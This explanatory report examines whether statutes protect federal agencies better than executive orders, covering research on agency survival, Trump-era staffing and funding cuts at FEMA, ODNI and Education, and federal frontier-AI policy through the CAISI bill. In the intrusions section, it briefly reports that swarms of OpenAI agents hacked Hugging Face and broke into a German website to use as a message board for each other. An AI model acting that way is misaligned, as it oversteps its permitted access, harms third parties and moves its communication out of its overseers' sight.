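Statutory agencies also tend to be larger than agencies created by other means, and large agencies have more employees and beneficiaries to defend them. Lewis controlled for each agency's initial budget, using the 247 agencies with usable figures. Statutory agencies still had a yearly risk of termination about 60 percent lower than the rest, so size does not seem to explain the difference. Leaving out temporary agencies did not remove it either.

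Weaker political support is harder to rule out as the reason bodies created by order end sooner. Howell and Lewis found that presidents are more likely to use an order when Congress is sharply divided and cannot pass a bill. Moving from a fairly united Congress to a fairly divided one raised the probability that a new agency would come from executive action by 10 to 18 percentage points. A body created by order because Congress could not agree on it starts with less political support, and it might have ended early even with a statute.

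Presidents often had to choose between an order and no agency at all. In 1941, when Congress would not pass any civil rights bill, Franklin Roosevelt created a committee by order to combat racial discrimination in the defense industries. The committee could investigate complaints but could not prosecute anyone. A bill to establish the committee by statute and let it issue enforceable orders died in a House committee. A president in Roosevelt's position would learn very little from comparing the lifespan of Roosevelt's committee with that of a statutory agency.

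Lewis's results in his 2004 article held up when he accounted for whether different parties controlled Congress and the White House when an agency began, and for several other measures of political conflict. But he had no direct measure of how strongly an agency's clients and allies supported it, so he used the type of work it did as a substitute. He estimated that a regulatory agency had about a 48 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies.

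A statute very likely adds some protection, but how much is less certain. The estimate that it halves the yearly risk is best read as the difference between agencies created by statute and agencies created by order, and the law accounts for only part of that difference.

### Moe's argument about future opponents

In 1989 the political scientist Terry Moe gave an influential explanation of why legislators write protections for agencies into statutes. The coalition that creates an agency knows that it will eventually lose power. If its opponents could easily redirect the agency, interest groups would value the new policy less and reward legislators less for passing it. So the coalition gives up some of its own control over the agency to limit what its opponents can do with it later. It can spell out the agency's duties in detail, place it outside the president's departments, give its leaders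 fixed terms or require members from both parties. Lewis, in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), makes a similar argument about when Congress shields agencies from the president.

Presidents seldom give agency leaders fixed terms when they act alone, and none of the agencies that Howell and Lewis traced to executive or secretarial orders had leaders with such terms. A statutory agency is therefore often better protected in several ways.

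Lewis noticed that the election that brings an agency's opponents to power may also give them the votes to repeal its protections, which is a gap in Moe's reasoning. Moe's explanation depends on how hard it is to pass laws in the United States, where a new majority often cannot pass what it wants. Lewis agreed that this matters but thought Congress also has less desire to abolish protected agencies. Presidents cannot easily pull such an agency toward their own positions, so its policies stay closer to the middle of Congress, which changes more slowly than the White House.

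Lewis supported this by studying fixed terms and rules on party balance, which do not make an agency legally harder to abolish. Agencies with these features still lasted longer, even after he accounted for their statutes, which suggests that something besides the difficulty of legislating protects them. However, he assumed that their policies were closer to Congress's preferences and could not measure this. The result for fixed terms was also fairly weak statistically.

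Lewis's own data show that this protection is limited. In the 2004 analysis, a change of party in the White House since an agency's creation raised its yearly risk of termination by 65 percent. In 2002 Lewis estimated that the risk more than tripled if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when an agency was created and the other party later controlled both. Fixed terms may also delay presidential control only briefly. Lewis cites research showing that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

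If, as Moe argues, legislators protect the agencies they expect opponents to attack, statutory agencies may face more determined opponents than bodies created by order, and a simple comparison would understate how much protection helps. Howell and Lewis's work suggests the comparison could also overstate it, because bodies created by order may have less support from the start. The available data cannot show which effect is larger.

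### A mine-safety agency that Congress replaced

The Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, once both helped develop the mining industry and enforced mine safety law. In May 1972, a fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho killed 91 miners. The following year, Interior Secretary Rogers Morton used a secretarial order to move enforcement into a separate Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration (MESA). The department divided its offshore regulator for much the same reason in 2010.

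In March 1976 two explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 26 people, including three federal inspectors. Congress passed the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act the next year. It replaced the Mining Enforcement and Safety Administration with the Mine Safety and Health Administration and put the new agency in the Labor Department, a transfer that no Interior secretary could have ordered. The law also put coal and other mines under one set of rules, gave miners more protection against retaliation and set up an independent commission to hear enforcement disputes.

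MESA lasted about five years, close to the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found the highest risk of termination. By Lewis's definition it would probably count as terminated, because its name, department and functions all changed. But its inspectors kept working with stronger legal backing, and the agency that absorbed them has now lasted more than 48 years. Morton's order may have made the statute easier to write, because Congress could transfer an existing enforcement agency, but it took a second disaster to get the statute passed.

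A 1910 law created MESA's parent, the Bureau of Mines, but Republicans still closed the bureau after they won control of Congress in the 1994 elections.

### A cyber board with no members

Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The Homeland Security Department set the board up in 2022 with members from government and private companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, so it depended on cooperation. In 2023 the department asked Congress to write the board into law and give it subpoena power, but Congress did not.

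The board completed three reviews. In the last, published in April 2024, it blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts. The board was examining Chinese attacks on American telephone companies when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The acting Homeland Security secretary then dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, including this board's, and the investigation stopped.

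Trump did not need to revoke Biden's order to leave the cyber board with nobody to do its work, so a study that counted revocations would have recorded the order as still in force. MESA would look like a failure in the same kind of data, even though its work continued under a stronger law. Congress could have given the cyber board's members fixed terms, as it has for the transportation board, but a statute could not have guaranteed that a president would fill the seats when those terms ended.

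## How statutory bodies are weakened without repeal

Congress can create an agency by law, but it relies on the president to staff and run it. A president who wants an agency to do less can leave its top jobs empty, cut its workforce, hold back its money, have another department do its work, or reorganize it internally. The agency still exists in law because none of these steps repeals the statute. Donald Trump's administration has used all five methods since January 2025.

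### Empty seats

A board usually needs a quorum, a minimum number of members, before it can act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which dates from the 2004 intelligence law, has five seats and a quorum of three. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one. The board still legally existed and kept some of its staff, but it could no longer vote to open an investigation or issue a report as a board. That May a federal judge ordered two of the three reinstated, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

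A president who removes a board's members can also nominate their replacements. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts that Trump fired Democratic members of several other agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against job discrimination. The commission had no quorum until October 2025, when the Senate confirmed a new member nominated by Trump.

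A vacancy does less damage at an agency with a single head, because an acting official can use most of the post's powers. But a vacancy still lets the administration avoid the conditions Congress set for the job. The law requires FEMA's administrator to be confirmed by the Senate and to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. According to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), the agency had no confirmed administrator between January 2025 and July 2026, and four people ran it temporarily, the highest turnover in at least 15 years. Trump nominated one of them, Cameron Hamilton, in May 2026, but the Senate had not confirmed him by July. States that sued FEMA over a canceled program also argued that two of the temporary heads served unlawfully. The judge declined to rule on that because both had already left, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s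 Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*.

### Staff cuts at the intelligence director's office

Statutes that create an office seldom fix the size of its staff. A 2004 statute created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but in August 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that it would shrink by more than 40 percent.

Bill Pulte, who became acting director in 2026 with no background in national security, made further cuts. In the first round, in June, he fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*). He announced a third round on July 10, after Trump had urged him to make the office smaller. He said he was removing "redundant, or non-critical, personnel" (The Straits Times (2026), *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions*). On July 28,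 hours before a Senate vote on his successor, he announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of terminations, but did not disclose how many people the new round affected (DiMolfetta (2026), *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

By November the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the people who had left to come back, according to an NBC News story relayed in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). He evidently thought at least some of the later cuts had gone too far. It is hard to tell from the staff numbers how much intelligence work stopped. The 45 people who returned to their home agencies may have kept doing useful work there, and a source told CBS News that the staff in the first round of cuts had no tasks or outdated ones.

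### Money that expires

Congress usually gives an agency money to commit by a fixed date, often September 30, the last day of the government's fiscal year. An administration can therefore cancel spending by waiting until that date passes. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money this way, but it is unclear who can enforce it. In September 2025, four days before $4 billion in foreign aid would expire, the Supreme Court let the administration keep it frozen. The Court found that the 1974 act probably prevented aid groups from suing over the money under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision.

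The Education Department came close to the same deadline a year later. In September 2026 a government lawyer told a federal judge that the department intended to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in research funds before the month ended, but asked the judge not to order the spending (Law360, *Ed. Dept. Says It Will Fund Research But Opposes Court Order*). That month judges ruled against the administration in suits over the withheld research money and canceled teacher-training grants (Lieberman 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*).

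Plaintiffs have also won when an agency ended a grant program that Congress was still funding. Washington State sued after FEMA terminated its $4 million grant for services to migrants released from federal custody. FEMA said the program no longer served its priorities. In May 2026 a judge found that this reason conflicted with Congress's purpose in providing the money, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Violated Law When It Ended Migrant Aid Grants, Judge Rules* (2026). In December 2025 another judge had ruled for a group of states over FEMA's program to protect communities before disasters strike, though FEMA denied that it had terminated that program.

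### Work that another department does

Under the Attorney General's old rule, only the officer named in a statute can perform the duty it assigns, so the president cannot transfer the Education Department's functions to other departments by order. The administration has instead used interagency agreements, under which one agency does work for another. The Secretary of Education keeps the legal power, while employees of other departments handle applications, payments and questions from states. In November 2025 the department announced six such agreements with four other departments. Under the largest, the Labor Department administers most federal grants to schools.

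At his confirmation hearing in July 2026, Keith Sonderling, the nominee for Labor Secretary, argued that the Labor Department was giving administrative support and had not taken over education policy (Miranda (2026), in *Labor nominee defends administration’s strategy for shifting Education Department work*). Senate Democrats doubted that shifting the work would improve results for students. By then the Education Department had also begun giving the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services larger roles in civil rights and special education. It promised that services and protections would not change, but critics were unconvinced (Miranda (2026), in *Education's latest handoff tests the limits of its downsizing strategy*).

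Sonderling's distinction matters legally. If Labor's staff process grants under rules set by the Secretary of Education, the secretary still performs the function. If Labor's staff decide which states have met the conditions for the money, and the secretary signs whatever they send, the function has in practice moved to Labor. Outsiders will have trouble telling which is happening. The administration's wider aim is clear, since it was still pressing to close the department in September 2026 (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump Admin. Touts Ed. Dept.'s Help for States*). A later secretary could cancel the agreements, but would then need staff to do the work.

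### Reorganization within a department

A department can also weaken a bureau by moving it. Government Executive reported in September 2026 that the Agriculture Department expected to keep no more than 2,000 of its 4,600 employees in the Washington area and send the rest to five regional hubs. Relocation need not close any office, but a bureau loses the employees who decide not to move. A judge temporarily paused the relocations that month.

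6 U.S.C. § 452, *Reorganization*, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security an unusually explicit power to reorganize the department. The secretary may move functions among the department's officers and may "establish, consolidate, alter, or discontinue" its units, either through the reorganization plan that accompanied the department's creation in 2002 or by notifying the relevant committees of Congress, explaining the reasons and waiting 60 days. The committees do not have to agree. The secretary cannot use the first method to abolish anything that the Homeland Security Act established or requires. The limit on the second method is broader and protects any unit, program or function that any statute requires.

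In July 2005, Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that he would use the 60-day method to move disaster preparedness from FEMA to a new directorate, so that FEMA could concentrate on response and recovery. Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in late August, before the change took effect, so the reorganization cannot explain the government's poor response. But it showed Congress how easily a secretary could divide the agency. In October 2006, the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA.

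The same law added 6 U.S.C. § 316, *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency*, which requires the department to keep FEMA as a distinct entity and exempts it entirely from section 452. The secretary may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions, or its capability to perform them, unless a later act specifically allows it. The secretary also may not divert FEMA's assets or functions to the lasting use of another part of the department. Staff can go on loan elsewhere only if FEMA can still do its job. In 2016 Congress made clear that both restrictions cover the department's joint task forces.

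Most laws that establish an agency protect only its existence. Congress also tried to protect FEMA's ability to do its job. But section 316 sets no minimum number of employees, and its main restrictions apply to the Homeland Security secretary. They do not mention the president or FEMA's own administrator, either of whom might also want a smaller agency.

### The plan to halve FEMA

In late 2025, senior Homeland Security officials under Secretary Kristi Noem told FEMA's leaders to submit a plan to halve the agency's staff. FEMA supervisors objected. The plan would have eliminated more than 11,000 positions, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed by the American Federation of Government Employees and other challengers.

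The department started with full-time disaster workers on fixed-term contracts, whom it could remove by letting their contracts expire. On December 31 it told FEMA that the agency had no authority to renew those contracts. Hundreds of workers received notice in January, some on the day their jobs ended. On January 22 the department paused the terminations because a severe winter storm was coming.

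The challengers argued that section 316 barred the secretary from ordering such cuts. They also relied on a November 2025 spending law that prohibited further reductions in federal positions. Conflicting accounts of who had ended nearly 200 of the jobs weakened the government's defense. Its lawyers attributed the decision to FEMA, but FEMA's acting head had testified that the department initiated it, according to E&E News' *Noem can be deposed in lawsuit over mass FEMA firings, judge says*. This mattered because section 316 restricts the secretary, so the challengers' claim under it would have been weaker if FEMA had chosen the cuts freely.

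On September 11, 2026, Judge Susan Illston ruled for the challengers. She found that the department had taken over staffing decisions that belonged to FEMA, and wrote that the 50 percent figure looked "as if pulled from thin air". *Trump admin 'unlawfully usurped the authority' of FEMA* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reports that she found violations of both the post-Katrina law and the spending law. She ordered no specific remedy and told the two sides to negotiate one (ABC News, *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts*, 2026).

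The ruling came 254 days after the department told FEMA to stop renewing contracts, and by then the department had abandoned cuts on that scale. Both FEMA and the department had new leaders, and FEMA had rehired some workers. In May, a council that Trump had appointed to review FEMA dropped its December draft's recommendation to halve the staff. The lawsuit may have influenced these decisions, but the storm and the change of leadership probably mattered too, so the decisions can't be attributed to section 316 alone.

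It did not stop FEMA from shrinking in other ways. In the 2025 fiscal year more than 4,300 employees left, 55 percent more than the year before, although FEMA also hired about 2,900 people. The agency averaged about 25,100 employees that year and had about 21,000 in April 2026. SEJ's *FEMA Could Still Lose More Jobs Despite Court Ruling* (2026) points out that Illston's ruling does not require the government to rehire the thousands who left in these earlier reductions, and that the administration can still try to push more disaster work to the states.

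Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor, argued after the ruling that better technology would let FEMA do more with fewer people (Heckman (2026), in *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce*). FEMA had not done the analysis to support this claim, though it may prove true for some tasks. GAO found that the agency withdrew its strategic plan in 2025 and then cut staff without assessing how many people it needed. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a new plan and begin proper workforce planning.

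The effect of the cuts on disaster relief is less certain. When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, 15 percent of FEMA's main field workforce was available. The share had been lower before the cuts, at 4 percent in November 2024, because two hurricanes had already drawn so many people into the field. The evidence is better on call centers, where GAO linked trouble helping Texas survivors to staff reductions.

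### Two Supreme Court orders in July 2025

Illston's FEMA ruling came from a lawsuit that began as a challenge to the administration's staff cuts across the government. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to plan large layoffs, and the White House budget office and the government's personnel office told them how to write the plans. Unions and local governments sued in April. Illston froze the layoffs in May because she thought the president needed authority from Congress for such a broad reorganization. According to Just Security's summary, she reasoned that agencies have no discretion to reorganize in ways that prevent them from carrying out their legal duties.

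On July 8, in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, the Supreme Court lifted the freeze and let cuts at 19 agencies continue during the appeals. The Court thought the government would probably succeed in showing that the president's order and the instructions to agencies were lawful, but it expressed no view on the legality of any agency's plan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result because the order told agencies to act consistently with the law, while Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. The challengers could still contest individual plans, and they eventually won on FEMA's.

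Six days later the Court issued a similar order in *McMahon v. New York*. Without explanation, it suspended a judge's order that the Education Department take back nearly 1,400 dismissed workers. The judge had reasoned that the department could not perform its statutory duties without them. The department had about 4,100 employees when Trump took office and planned to keep about 2,200. The administration had conceded that only Congress could abolish the department and described the layoffs as streamlining. In dissent, Sotomayor, joined by Jackson and Justice Elena Kagan, argued that the president was dismantling the department by firing the people it needed to function.

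The *McMahon* order did not decide whether the layoffs were legal or how many employees a department must keep to carry out its statutes. Both orders were temporary, but a temporary order can settle much of the dispute in practice, because dismissed employees take other jobs while the appeals continue.

In September 2025 Judge William Alsup found that the personnel office had illegally directed agencies to fire recently hired workers. He did not order their reinstatement, partly because he expected the Supreme Court to overrule him. He also noted that agencies had changed so much that many workers "would have no post to return to" (Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*).

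### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the power to remove

The administration won a much broader and more permanent ruling on June 29, 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that this restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected members of the same commission.

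Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officers who use it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court treated issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as executive power. The president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The same day, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

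The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints, or what its reasoning means for ordinary civil servants. It also did not address the Tax Court and similar bodies. Sotomayor predicted "chaos" in the lower courts and saw no principled reason to exempt only the Federal Reserve.

After *Slaughter*, a fixed term does little to protect a commissioner whom the president wants to dismiss. Terry Moe and David Lewis thought such terms helped protect agencies. Lewis's data came from years when the 1935 precedent still stood, so his result may not hold for newer agencies.

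The Congressional Research Service lists two ways Congress could respond, which are to set quorum rules or to require more than a simple majority for a commission to act. Requiring a larger majority might force a president's appointees to win over a member of the other party. A quorum rule is riskier because a president who wants a commission to do nothing could disable it by firing its members, though the rule would also let the Senate block a commission by refusing to confirm new ones. Taking powers back from the commissions would be harder still. Justice Neil Gorsuch expected a president to veto such a bill, so Congress might need two-thirds majorities.

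### How strong is each side's case?

The administration's best argument is that running the executive branch is the president's job. Congress rarely specifies how many people an agency must employ and often gives secretaries broad authority over their departments. On this view, a president may decide that an agency has too many staff and tell its head to reduce the number within the law. The Supreme Court's order in the unions' case gives this argument some support, and *Slaughter* strongly supports the president's control over senior officials. The government's lawyers also argue that courts should stay out of many of these disputes because federal employees are supposed to take complaints about dismissal to a separate board. Lower courts had rejected that argument before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown-Linked Layoffs Paused by California Judge*.

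The challengers argue that an agency needs people to carry out the duties Congress assigned it, such as inspecting, paying or investigating, so a large enough cut has the same effect as repealing the law. They say a president should not be able to end statutory programs through layoffs, since even a reorganization plan could not end them after 1977. They also point out that agencies must give sensible reasons for their decisions, and nobody could explain the 50 percent target.

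The administration has the stronger argument on removing commissioners and on ordering agencies to make plans. The challengers' case is strongest when Congress has been specific, as it was about FEMA's capability and the purpose of a grant. The hardest cases are those where a law assigns a duty but leaves the staffing to the department. A court would then have to decide how badly an agency can perform before it is violating the law, and *McMahon* offers no guidance on that.

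### The protection that remains

A statute can still give employees, states and grant recipients grounds to sue, but a vague duty is difficult to enforce. The FEMA challengers could cite a ban on reducing the agency's capability. A law that merely establishes an office and leaves its size to the director would give challengers a much weaker case.

Spending laws can give agencies added protection, but that protection usually expires. The November 2025 law that ended a government shutdown banned further cuts to federal positions, and Congress extended the ban only into February 2026. While the ban was in force, Judge Illston ordered six agencies to cancel layoffs they had carried out around the shutdown and to reinstate hundreds of workers (Law &amp; Crime's *'Cannot be retroactively repaired'*). To protect an agency over several administrations, Congress would have to keep renewing such a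 ban.

A body that survives in law also gives a later official something to rebuild. Clayton could invite staff back to the intelligence office without asking Congress to create it again, and use the powers the 2004 law gave his post. If a president abolishes a body created by order, a successor can sign a new order, but may also have to find a budget for the body and persuade agencies to cooperate with it again.

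Rebuilding an agency's staff takes much longer than cutting it. By May 2026, more than 6,400 people had left FEMA since Trump took office, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says*, and that summer the agency was trying to fill nearly 350 priority jobs. FEMA officials told GAO that the agency had lost experienced people and institutional knowledge through the departures. New employees will need time to learn the work.

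## Federal orders and bills on frontier AI since 2023

Congress has not passed a law to regulate frontier AI models. Since October 2023, two presidents have made policy through executive orders, departmental announcements and voluntary agreements with companies. Congress has also not passed a law establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests these models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. FEMA's employees could sue under a law that protected the agency's capability, but no such law protects CAISI.

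| Date | Action | New duties for AI companies | Change inside the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Reports on the largest models, until January 2025 | New tasks for many agencies, and a chief AI officer in each |
| November 1, 2023 | AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025 | None | A testing office within NIST |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | None | The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough for early government access |
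| September 29, 2026 | Accord with six companies | Voluntary pledges only | None |
| September 29, 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | None | Officials write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" |

### Biden's order of October 2023

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. In its opening section, he warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers and threaten national security. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, such as writing guidance and hiring specialists.

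One part of Biden's order required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were developing a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they secured the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Trump had used to keep meat processors open in 2020. But the order gave nobody the power to stop a company from releasing a model, even if its reports were alarming.

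In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's order, 448 days after Biden signed it. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order.

Revoking the order did not automatically undo everything agencies had done under it. Three days later, Trump signed another order directing officials to review that work and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. The reporting requirement ended, though a later president could probably restore it if Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. Some internal changes lasted, including the chief AI officer positions, which the administration kept in its April 2025 guidance.

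### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. The order required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI but did not mention an institute. The department set one up within NIST to do this work, so the institute remained when Trump revoked the order.

Its legal position was much like that of the Minerals Management Service. A department had created it, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in March 2024 without establishing it in law. It had no power to make companies cooperate, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release.

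The institute's first director left in February 2025. On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would be renamed CAISI (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). He took "safety" out of the name and argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also had to assess foreign AI systems.

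Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is best known for attacking what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "onerous regulations", but it also expanded CAISI's work to include evaluating frontier models for national security risks. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

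The testing work continued after the order that prompted it ended, the presidency changed parties and the institute was renamed, but with more emphasis on national security and competition with China. The office survived mainly because Trump's officials found a use for it, and no statute would have stopped Lutnick from closing it.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much greater hacking ability than earlier ones. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal researcher Charlie Bullock writes that administration officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to override state safety laws. After Mythos, he writes, their statements and actions changed markedly.

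The White House planned to hold a signing in May for an order on advanced AI but called off the signing. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after the announcement. The order is an example of a government responding to a demonstrated capability before any disaster had happened.

The text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with cybersecurity. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal computer systems and to set up, with industry, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

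Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, consults other officials and then decides which models meet the threshold.

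The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer could ask whether a model under development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This limited release may come well before a public launch. The government and the developer would choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.

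The order does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they only consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director. Trump told other agencies to use their own authority and did not transfer any legal function out of the Commerce Department. This gave the NSA the main say over which models the government would examine for cyber risks.

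The last part of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This only tells officials how to read that section. It does not ban licensing, and it would not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law or another president from interpreting an existing statute more broadly. It also gives up little presidential power, because Trump would have needed a statute to impose a general licensing requirement. Its main effect was probably to reassure companies that early access would remain voluntary.

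It is harder to judge how voluntary the approach is in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A company that wants federal contracts or good relations with the White House has reasons to cooperate even if it could legally refuse. But under an informal understanding, officials have nothing to enforce against a developer that goes ahead, and the developer has no clear right to appeal if officials object.

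The 60-day deadline fell on August 1. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the invitation two days later.

### Intrusions and an accord

*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In early September the public learned that OpenAI agents had also broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about the break-in for weeks without disclosing it. The Senate was in recess until September 14.

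Trump invited the heads of the leading companies to the White House on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended), and to give their oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking. They also agreed to independent audits and to have an independent committee of each company's board review their progress.

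Trump called the accord "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration announced no way to enforce it. Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to find. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the commitments "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs a research center on the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

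On October 4, Trump used social media to announce a Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members Trump named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, but Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

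Tom Ridge's homeland security office started in a similar way, though George W. Bush at least set out its duties in an executive order. Unlike Ridge, the leaders of Clayton's group run their own agencies and can use the authority those agencies already have, but the task force gives them no additional authority.

The group has produced some results. The September accord had no dates, but on December 3 the White House published a schedule it had agreed with the companies. Each promised to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December. By January 31, 2027, they are supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to convene the independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain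 voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The accord may still change how the companies behave. Its dates help journalists, investors and members of Congress see which companies have fallen behind, and a company may find it awkward to abandon a public promise to the president. But if an auditor found a serious problem in January, the accord would not authorize any official to halt the model.

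### The renaming order

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, identifies the order as Executive Order 14434 and says it covers official communications and documents other than statutes.

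According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, existing legal definitions stayed the same. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is still in the U.S. Code, which an executive order cannot amend. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), but Congress would have to enact it.

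Even the change in vocabulary has been uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies were still using "AI" more than two months after the president told them to stop.

### A bill to write CAISI into law

Congress has considered writing the testing office into law almost since it opened. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar center at NIST. A Senate committee had approved its own version that summer. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

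The Science Committee returned to the idea in 2026 with H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, and approved it by 29 votes to 0. The draft prepared for the vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), still has a section titled "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", which would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The new name would keep the initials CAISI, though one line at the end of the draft still uses the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

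Under the June 22 draft, the center would make voluntary agreements with developers to test their models, including in classified settings, for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and help NIST develop voluntary standards. Its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts at higher salaries than the civil service normally allows.

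The draft would give the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". If a company gave the center information for its testing work, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent.

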